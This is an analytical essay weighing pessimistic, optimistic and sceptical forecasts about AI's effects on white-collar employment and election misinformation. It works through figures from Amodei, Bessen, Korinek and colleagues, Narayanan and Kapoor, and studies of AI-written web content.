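In May 2025 Amodei told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so the one-year version of the forecast has already failed, while the five-year version runs until May 2030.

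Suppose half of entry-level office jobs disappeared and none of the people who lost them found other work. To raise unemployment from 4 to 10 percent, those jobs would have to make up about 12 percent of the labour force before the losses. To raise it to 20 percent, they would have to make up about 32 percent, far more than junior office staff plausibly do. The forecast's upper figure therefore implies heavy losses among experienced workers or outside offices.

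Other people in the industry made similar predictions. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that companies would probably have AI that year that could code like a mid-level engineer, which would eventually reduce the need for human programmers. *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans* (Nolan, 2025) reports that two Anthropic researchers expected widespread automation of white-collar work within a few years. Zuckerberg's prediction about ability has largely come true, since Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, but that doesn't settle how many programmers they will employ. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more optimistic, arguing that a lamplighter could not have imagined today's prosperity.

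Amodei used the figure again in January 2026, writing that within one to five years AI would "disrupt" half of all entry-level office jobs, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is a weaker claim than the one Axios had reported, because a job can be disrupted without disappearing. He also repeated the 1–5 year range, which moved the deadline from May 2030 to January 2031.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him as saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this 10 percent expands until people produce about ten times as much. This is the familiar argument that lower prices create more demand. Amodei immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could bring "big disruption". In June he wrote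 that there is a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and lasting job loss whatever companies do, and suggested that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Lichtenberg describes this as moderation followed by renewed alarm. The statements can also fit a single view, that rising demand would save most jobs if people had enough time to adjust. But a "decent possibility" with no date is a much more cautious forecast than losing half of all entry-level jobs in five years.

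Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is even more cautious. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. He did see softer hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, so he and Amodei agree on who is most at risk.

### Why pessimists don't want to wait for proof

Amodei and others described to Axios how they feared the losses would unfold. AI companies keep improving their models while the government says little and most workers pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", employers see how much they could save. They first stop creating jobs and replacing people who leave, which causes no layoffs, and then use AI to replace the remaining workers. Axios already required its managers to explain why AI could not do a job before they could hire for it.

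Official figures would also arrive late. Anthropic (2026) notes in its Economic Policy Framework that governments built their statistics for slower-moving economies and do not yet track AI's effects quickly or in enough detail. Remedies also take time to set up. During the pandemic, many American states took months to set up emergency extensions of unemployment insurance. Anthropic also proposes giving every American an investment account, which would have to start before any disruption is visible because the money needs years to grow.

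Suppose AI has displaced 1 percent of workers by the time statisticians are sure of it, and legislation then takes three years. If the share doubles every year, it will reach 8 percent before help arrives. If it grows by only a tenth of a percentage point each year, it will reach 1.3 percent, and the delay will have done little harm. The case for early action therefore depends on rapid growth, which is disputed. The argument can justify inexpensive precautions, such as better statistics, even for someone who thinks rapid growth unlikely, but it is not evidence that rapid growth will happen.

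### What would change their minds

Almost no reassuring figure can refute a prediction that harm will stay hidden, so it matters whether pessimists say what evidence would prove them wrong. Anthropic's framework comes closest to doing so on jobs. It links its policies to unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks, and advises governments also to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income. But these are thresholds for doing more, and the framework sets no level at which the company would conclude that its fears were mistaken. It describes even 5 percent unemployment as a state in which the headline figures look normal while people struggle to adapt.

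Amodei's original forecast is easier to test because it has a date. If unemployment is still below 10 percent in May 2030 and firms are hiring about as many junior office workers as before, the forecast was wrong. Farid's prediction about human vision also has a rough deadline, mid-2028, and researchers could check it by testing whether people can still tell real images from fake ones better than chance.

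Norden had feared that chatbots would become a new source of election falsehoods, partly because they tend to agree with their users. His team posed as believers in conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots, but every chatbot disputed every theory. The result "really surprised" him, though he warned that it might not last.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A company that sells AI gains if customers and investors believe that its product can replace employees. Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting the abilities of Anthropic's latest model. He summed up his critics' view as "You're just hyping it up," and answered that they should ask themselves what would happen if the warnings were right. This is a fair point about the stakes, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely.

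The policies he supports are a better reply. In the same interview he suggested a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and said it was obviously not in his economic interest. Anthropic has since said that it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent. Neither policy would cost the company anything until a government adopted it, and both would also apply to its competitors. Still, a firm that wanted only to advertise would have little reason to ask for higher taxes.

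Amodei also rejects advice from within the industry that AI needs "better marketing", writing that people worry because the risks are real. That some of his peers see public fear as a problem suggests that alarm can hurt sales even if it also helps them. Lichtenberg raises the opposite suspicion about Amodei's milder tone in May 2026, when Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and may have had more to gain from reassurance. If self-interest can explain both the alarm and the reassurance, it does little to show which is correct.

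The companies' interest matters more when it comes to the data. McCrory judges which occupations are most exposed partly from records of how customers use Claude, which outsiders cannot collect. In its framework, Anthropic concedes that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story" and asks governments to require AI developers, including itself, to report how businesses use their models and what happens to the workers.

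## The case that AI will leave people better informed and better off

A language model can tailor a falsehood to a retired farmer who worries about mail ballots, but it can also explain to that farmer how officials count the ballots. Those who think AI will leave people better informed expect such explanations to matter more than the falsehoods. Optimists about jobs expect people to buy far more of whatever AI makes cheaper, and workers to move to tasks AI can't do.

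### A patient source of answers

The investor Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, promised every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful". Patience matters for correcting false beliefs because people who believe a conspiracy theory usually have particular reasons, such as an odd shadow in a photograph. A newspaper correction may address none of these reasons, and a friend may know too little to reply. A chatbot can answer them one by one, and in trials such conversations have reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But trial participants talk to the chatbot because researchers ask them to, and a believer at home may never start the conversation. A company could also build an equally patient chatbot to spread falsehoods.

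Much useful information is available but hard to understand, such as a tax letter, a court ruling or a leaflet on a drug's side effects. People with money can pay a lawyer or an accountant to explain it. A chatbot can give everyone some of that help, in their own language. Amodei went further in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggesting that democracies could provide AI services that autocracies lack the technical means to block.

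Software could also help fact-checkers work faster. They spend much of their time finding claims worth checking and noticing when a politician repeats one they have already checked. Tools from the British charity Full Fact transcribe speeches and match new claims to old verdicts. This shortens the delay that worries Farid, but only for claims already checked.

Easier fact-checking could also restore some trust in true stories, which lose the most credibility when people doubt everything. But the tools would have to confirm genuine reports reliably, and the chatbots that Norden's team tested often judged fake images to be real.

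### From a cheaper task to more work

The optimistic argument about jobs runs through prices, as in the earlier example of the translators. AI makes a service cheaper to provide, competing firms pass the saving on, and customers buy more. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a rule for employment in a trade:

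percentage change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

Employment therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose 100 lawyers write 1,000 wills a week, each of which takes four hours and costs $400. AI halves the time, and the price falls to $200. Compounding the rule over this large change gives:

| Elasticity | Wills sold per week | Lawyers needed |
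|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 |

The example assumes that the whole price pays for lawyers' time. If half of the $400 covers rent and insurance, halving the time lowers the price only to $300. Even at an elasticity of 2, the firms then sell 1,778 wills and need 89 lawyers. The number of lawyers can also fall if firms keep part of the saving as profit.

Optimists often call this mechanism the Jevons paradox, after the British economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the total use of coal. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies it to office workers and predicts a "Jevons employment effect".

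In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew rapidly. The industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but by 2011 it employed 16,000. Bessen argues that when cloth was expensive, lower prices let people buy clothes they badly needed, but once they had enough clothes and curtains, further price cuts did little to increase sales. An occupation that grows when AI first makes its work cheaper may therefore shrink later.

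Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for most occupations. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, written for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) asked the company's model GPT-5.4 to estimate it. The model rated demand for software developers and graphic designers among the most responsive, and gave teachers an elasticity of only 0.3 to 0.45. Richmond combined these estimates with scores for exposure and for how much each job needs a human, and found that 12 percent of US jobs could grow because of AI, 24 percent may shrink as their tasks change, 18 percent face a higher risk of automation, and 46 percent will change less in the short term. The jobs that may shrink or face a higher risk of automation outnumber those that could grow by three and a half to one. Richmond warns that these figures are not forecasts.

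Strong demand is also not enough to protect jobs if AI can do the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that human skill must be hard to replace. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At an elasticity of 4, firms created enough positions for both people and AI, and unemployment rose by 0.7 points.

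### The tasks that remain and the tasks that appear

When AI automates part of a job, the worker can spend the freed time on the rest of it. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with a model by economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. The model calculates the value of the work by multiplying together the quality of all its tasks, so one badly done task spoils the whole product, as one faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

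If software takes over two of a job's four two-hour tasks, the worker has four hours for each remaining task. If quality rises in proportion to time, each is done twice as well, and the job's output quadruples, provided the software matches the worker's old standard. Even if the software did its tasks only half as well as the worker had, output would not fall. The assumption about time is generous, since a lawyer who spends four hours with a client instead of two probably doesn't give advice twice as good.

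But when software can do the last task in a job, the worker is no longer needed. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on AI exposure but do seven or eight different tasks. The model also implies that a worker's pay could rise for years and then collapse.

Amodei has said that people will do the remaining 10 percent of a job. If everyone then produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers buy ten times as much. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remaining work may suit fewer people. Accounting clerks who no longer do routine bookkeeping handle exceptions and clients instead, which can raise their pay while reducing their numbers.

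Displaced workers may also find jobs in other trades. Customers who pay less for a will can spend the difference elsewhere, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the resulting growth can raise demand for labour in work that machines don't do. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, farming employed 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now, yet the decline did not leave a matching share of workers without jobs. The essay cites Imas's prediction that spending will shift towards goods and services that people value partly because a human made or provided them.

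Andreessen's technology investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, makes the boldest version of this case in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. It calls the fear of mass unemployment a "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but their workers' average pay has risen from 87 to 99 percent of the average for all workers. These figures show that new work appeared, but they don't show whether the former bookkeepers got it.

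*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites census research showing that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but appeared at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates.

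### Whether weaker workers gain most

Some optimists expect AI to narrow the gap between workers. The best-known workplace study, published by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2025, found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, and by more among less experienced and less skilled staff, according to a summary in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* The economics blog Conversable Economist reports the same pattern, called "skill compression", across many settings. If this pattern holds, people without expensive training could do work that now requires it.

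del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find this pattern mainly in simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones is mixed. They also warn that some novices merely paste in what the AI wrote, which teaches them little. And a firm whose beginners each do more may hire fewer beginners, so the benefit to them again depends on demand.

### Large growth forecasts and what they assume

Forecasts of economic growth vary widely, even among the AI industry figures cited in Moll and Imas's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider 4 to 5 percent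 a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Even that would be unusual. The economist Diane Coyle notes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that the spread of broadband added about one point to US growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5 percent.

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, show which assumptions produce which growth rate. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios for 2030:

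| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on a task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
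| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The first three assumptions multiply, so moderate disagreements about each produce a much larger one about growth. The assumed values rise by factors of 2.5, 3 and about 2.7 from the modest to the extreme scenario (the last on the logarithmic scale the model uses for productivity). Multiplied together, these factors give about 20, roughly the ratio between the two GDP gains. The economists put the first two shares at 14 and 10 percent for mid-2026, which implies that people do about 1.4 percent of work tasks with AI. The extreme scenario requires that figure to reach 30 percent within three and a half years.

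Coyle objects that such models estimate how much more people could produce but seldom account for why anyone would want the extra output. This matters for jobs too, because the lawyers in the example keep their work only if people want more wills.

### Growth without enough good jobs

Amodei expects both explosive growth and lasting job loss, and the extreme scenario shows how both could happen. For every 100 the economy would have produced without AI, workers would have earned 60. With AI it produces 132.4, of which workers receive 45.2 percent, or 59.8, so they earn no more as a group although the country is a third richer. Unemployment reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among office and professional workers, whose pay ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other occupations, such as construction, is 34 percent higher. Much of the harm results from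 the scenario's assumption that AI does most of its work without people, which can't be inferred from a growth forecast alone.

Sam Altman's optimism depends more on the time frame. In December 2025 he said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" but expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years (Fortune, 2026). By May 2026 he had admitted he was wrong about AI's effect on white-collar jobs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs prophecies*). He now thinks a general collapse in employment is unlikely, though he still expects customer support work to largely disappear (The Next Web, *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*). Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the study of young workers' payrolls, also thinks a collapse is unlikely but expects an effect on entry-level jobs (Slashdot, 2026, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse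 Is Unlikely*, citing the Washington Post).

### Predictions that can be checked

Some optimists have made forecasts with numbers and dates. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reports Musk's guess about growth in 2027, and EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports a forecast by the economist Gad Levanon.

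| Who | Prediction for the United States | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Peter McCrory | AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 |
| Elon Musk | Growth of about 4% in 2027 | Early 2028 |
| a16z | At the current rate, job postings for developers pass their pre-pandemic level | 2028 |
| Gad Levanon | Average growth of 3–4% a year, barring a recession | End of 2031 |
| Dario Amodei | Growth of 10–15% a year | No date |
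| Sam Altman | Customer support work largely disappears | No date |

EconoTimes also describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds were four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 percent.

Growth of 4 percent in 2027 would not by itself prove Musk right about the cause, because spending on data centres counts towards GDP even if AI makes no one more productive. Andreessen's claim about tutors includes no number, but researchers could test it by giving chatbots to a random half of a large group and measuring a year later which half is better at telling true news from false.

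## The case that both forecasts go beyond the evidence

Pessimists and optimists both reason from what AI can produce. Norden's team got a chatbot to write a hundred prompts for election fakes, and Andreessen expects every child to have a tireless tutor, but neither point shows how many people will see the fakes or learn from the tutor. Other researchers think the size of AI's effect depends mostly on whether people notice, believe, buy or adopt what it makes, and that this changes much more slowly than the technology does. Some of them still expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades.

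### Why more falsehood need not mean more false belief

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of falsehoods raises consumption only if people want more of them than they can already find. Falsehoods were cheap to make before ChatGPT and, unlike much good journalism, free to read, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. Most of the consumption came from a small, very active group. These people had no special access to falsehoods but went looking for them, and they tended to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find all over the world but more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply.

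The same reasoning applies to quality. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and still often just put a false caption on a real picture, because a crude fake is good enough if it supports a story the audience already favours. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, add that people judge a video largely by who shares it. A poor phone clip from the BBC will have more influence than a flawless one from an unknown account, and AI can't improve that account's reputation. This argument is weaker when the fake imitates a trusted source, as the cloned voice of Biden did.

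Reliable content is far more common than falsehood. For falsehood to gain more overall, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content, according to a 2022 research note by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier that *Misinformation reloaded?* cites. If a reader sees 95 reliable stories and 5 false ones, making each reliable story 1 percent more appealing has the same total effect as making each false one 19 percent more appealing. But in this calculation a true story about the weather can offset a false one about where to vote, so it describes the overall mix of information better than the harm.

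Making a fake is only part of the cost of misleading people. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that the bottleneck is reaching an audience, and cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had made a similar point. Suppose a forger pays $1,000 for a convincing video and $20,000 to put it in front of a million people. If AI cuts the cost of the video to $1, the total falls by less than 5 percent, to $20,001. But a forger who hopes a post will go viral pays nothing for distribution, and a hundred cheap fakes give that forger a hundred chances. Skeptics reply that fakes compete for limited attention with sport, gossip and one another, so the hundredth adds much less than the first.

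AI might ease the bottleneck if chatbots posed as people on social media, befriended users and told them falsehoods. In 2023 the three researchers set this possibility aside as "entirely speculative".

### What campaigns have learned about persuasion

Seeing a fake doesn't necessarily change people's minds. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that even professionals with large budgets find persuasion hard. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet an earlier analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters changed turnout slightly. When researchers removed political advertisements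 from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

These results are good evidence that one more political message rarely changes a vote. They are weaker evidence about a fake that gives voters the wrong election date, which can mislead them without changing their opinion of a candidate. Simon and Altay also accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate. Their paper deals only with broadly democratic countries, and in 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that most of their evidence came from rich countries.

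Two of the supporting arguments from 2023 had weakened by 2025. In 2023 the researchers wrote that language models had too little information about individual users to tailor content well. In 2025 Simon and Altay noted that ChatGPT and Gemini could store users' preferences and that models could be used to guess a person's location and occupation from public posts. The researchers also wrote in 2023 that they knew of no reason why AI would help liars far more than journalists. In the later article, Simon and Altay assumed that cheaper production does help liars more, because newsrooms fear for their reputations, but they didn't estimate by how much.

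Simon and Altay kept their conclusion but now rely more on demand and on experiments. In one set of experiments, GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but tailoring them to the reader did not clearly increase the effect. This is evidence against the value of tailoring, but not against AI's ability to persuade.

Simon and Altay (2025) also think alarm can do harm. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, they warn that voters who hear that AI is corrupting elections may doubt honest results. They cite a survey in which people who followed more news about AI worried more about its role in election falsehoods, though worried people may also seek out such news. They concede that, in the long run, overreacting to AI may do less harm than underreacting.

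### Work changes at the pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is something like a separate species, beyond human control. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor. They distinguish new methods, the products companies make from them, and people's adoption of those products. In an example from a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the spread of that tool through law firms is diffusion. Economic effects come with diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

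One obstacle is reliability. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that if an AI agent with 70 percent accuracy always succeeds on the same tasks, a company can hand those tasks over, but if it fails unpredictably on 30 percent of attempts at any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Checking can still take less time than doing the work, so poor reliability reduces the savings from AI but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

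Another obstacle is the work that surrounds the automated task. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software development into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Narayanan estimates that writing takes perhaps a third of the total time. If AI made it instantaneous, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much, because the rest of the work would still take as long as it does now. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents multiplied the lines of code by eight but raised the number of software releases by only 30 percent, which is within that limit. The limit would rise if AI also took over much of the deciding and testing.

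They also doubt that AI caused the layoffs companies blame on it. Block, a financial technology firm, cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices to tick a box if automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. But employers may have reasons not to tick the box, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think AI affects jobs mainly by slowing hiring, which layoff notices don't cover.

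Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. They take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. But people whose jobs were cut in anticipation of AI have still lost them.

### Small, unknown and lasting effects

People who call fears about AI exaggerated may mean that its effects so far are small, that nobody yet knows how large they are, or that they will stay small. Current data can show that the effects so far are small, but concluding that they will stay small also requires a reason to think that whatever limits them today will last.

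*What is really happening to jobs?* (2026) is by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). McEntarfer used to run the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They judge that AI's effect on total employment is probably small now, partly because unemployment has risen about as much in the jobs least exposed to AI as in the most exposed. They consider it an open question whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers. They make no forecast and call the early evidence "hardly the last word".

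The labour economist Guy Berger does make forecasts, though he advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) considers the average effect so far very small but expects heavy "gross" disruption, meaning that many people will have to change jobs or tasks even if total employment hardly changes. For example, if 3 million office jobs disappeared while 3 million opened in care and construction, the total would be the same, but many bookkeepers would face a costly move. Berger expects such changes to come in irregular bursts, occupation by occupation, over years and probably decades.

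| | So far | Not yet known | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Altay, on elections | AI mattered little in 2024 | Effects in poorer or less democratic countries | Effects stay small for the foreseeable future |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on work | No AI-driven mass layoffs in software | Which workers will gain or lose | Very large change over decades |
| SIEPR, on jobs | Small effect overall | How much AI has hurt young workers | No forecast |
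| Berger, on jobs | Very small on average, larger in software | How far any forecast can be trusted | Much disruption, but probably no lasting mass unemployment |

In this table only Simon and Altay expect effects to stay small, and only on elections. They argue that better models don't increase people's attention or their appetite for falsehood. On jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest when they write that AI won't replace software engineers, but they still expect it to change which engineers prosper. Their term "normal technology" may be part of the reason some readers wrongly conclude that they expect jobs to hardly change. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asks whether the term suits a view that seems to allow for AI that could do much of people's work within a few decades.

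Optimists and pessimists in the industry often skip over what AI has done so far. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, Smith (2026), an economics writer who lives in San Francisco, reports that almost everyone he knows there believes AI's main economic effect is to displace workers, though most have no concrete argument for it. He calls the belief "an article of faith".

### How the position stands up to criticism

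AI did little damage in the 2024 elections, but that is limited evidence about later ones because fakes have improved so much since then. Simon and Altay can reply that they published their view in 2023, based on older research on persuasion, and that the election year went as they expected. But that research mostly concerns advertisements, campaign visits and news, so it is less informative about chatbots, which answer users' objections and which more people now consult for news.

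Evidence on work also goes out of date quickly. Many of the productivity studies in SIEPR's review tested early tools, such as the first versions of ChatGPT, and not agents that can work through a long task alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, because the main obstacles lie outside the models. They write that people shouldn't doubt this view after a breakthrough or find it more convincing after a disappointing model. Testing it therefore requires data on how people use AI and what happens to their work, not just on AI's progress.

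Critics think rapid progress will eventually remove the outside obstacles. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the disagreement depends on whether AI will learn to do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. If it does, people may no longer be needed to decide what to build or to check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society can still use law and policy to keep people accountable. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so jobs could disappear faster than they expect if governments and firms chose differently.

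A small average effect can also hide serious losses. Suppose young workers in exposed office jobs make up 1 percent of the workforce and AI has removed a fifth of their jobs. Total employment would fall by only 0.2 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. SIEPR's economists accept that national figures may miss pockets of disruption, and Berger calls such figures poor barometers of AI's effect. The argument about misinformation has the same problem. Simon and Altay find it reassuring that a narrow fringe consumes most misinformation, but a small group that acts on false beliefs can do a lot of harm.

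Finally, doubts about both forecasts are not evidence for a third, such as an average of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that one can't average their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The two views rest on different accounts of what causes change, and if Narayanan and Kapoor's account is mistaken, they expect to be "wrong wholesale". *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their account, arguing that gradual effects at the start don't show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. That is a fair criticism, since a share of jobs that doubles every two years also looks tiny for a long time. The main evidence on the other side is that earlier technologies took decades to transform economies while total employment grew, but people disagree about whether AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold.

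Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, that would also undermine Simon and Altay's argument, which relies on persuasion being difficult whoever attempts it.

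### What changed in 2026

Narayanan stated the limits of the thesis more openly in 2026. The 2025 guide acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. In his keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, he put this caveat in his main claim, arguing that the framework is correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, for example through self-improving AI. He also spoke of change over "a couple of decades", which is slightly more specific than the "decades" of the original essay.

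By October he was also arguing that researchers should try to change the outcome. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, he and the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger contend that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little to help them do more (Unger and Narayanan, 2026). If they are right that the direction of research is a choice, the historical record can't settle how many jobs AI will take.

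Narayanan doesn't think self-improving AI would put everyone out of work as soon as a laboratory built it, because companies would still have to make it reliable, connect it to their systems and satisfy regulators. The evidence against him would therefore be a sudden change in how quickly employers reorganise work around AI, rather than a laboratory's announcement alone.

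## How much AI-made falsehood circulates, and what harm it does

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that a larger supply of falsehoods need not lead people to believe more of them. Researchers have since estimated how much of the web's text AI writes, how many of the misleading pictures on one social network it made, and how much American campaigns spend on advertisements that use it. None of these estimates covers the whole internet, and only some concern falsehood.

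### AI-written text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from snapshots taken since January 2019 by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

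The researchers couldn't know who had written each page, so they used detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors flag some pages that people wrote and miss some that AI wrote. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the detectors on pages archived before 2022, when so little AI text was online that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the old bilingual ones. To measure misses, they used texts whose origin they knew. In one collection, the detector caught 72 percent of the English texts that AI had written.

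In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flags 26 percent of English-only pages today, the estimated share of AI pages is (26 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 32 percent, because the detector misses more AI pages than it flags human pages by mistake. If it flags 35 percent of bilingual pages, the estimate is only 15 percent, because most of those flags are false alarms. Without the correction, AI pages would wrongly appear more common among bilingual pages than among English-only ones. The study's statistical model uses a more elaborate version of this correction that accounts for language, length and page type, and its likely range for the whole web is 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

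The real uncertainty is probably wider than that. The researchers added a second detector for English pages, but it did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Pangram. In other languages, Pangram caught only 36 percent of the AI texts in the one collection available, which was written by models from around 2023. The true share is higher than the estimate if Pangram catches a smaller percentage of text from newer models, and lower if it catches a larger one.

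AI text is most common on sites that few other sites link to:

| Group of pages | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The least-linked 90% of sites | 27.5% |
| The roughly 900 most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

Readers therefore probably see less AI text than the 24 percent suggests. Visokay and colleagues also calculate how a person who followed links at random would divide their time. The most-linked sites hold about 4 percent of the pages but would receive 30 percent of that time. Combining these shares with the estimates for each group suggests that the person would be on a page with AI text roughly 16 to 21 percent of the time. Real people don't follow links at random, but they too spend much of their time on a few large sites.

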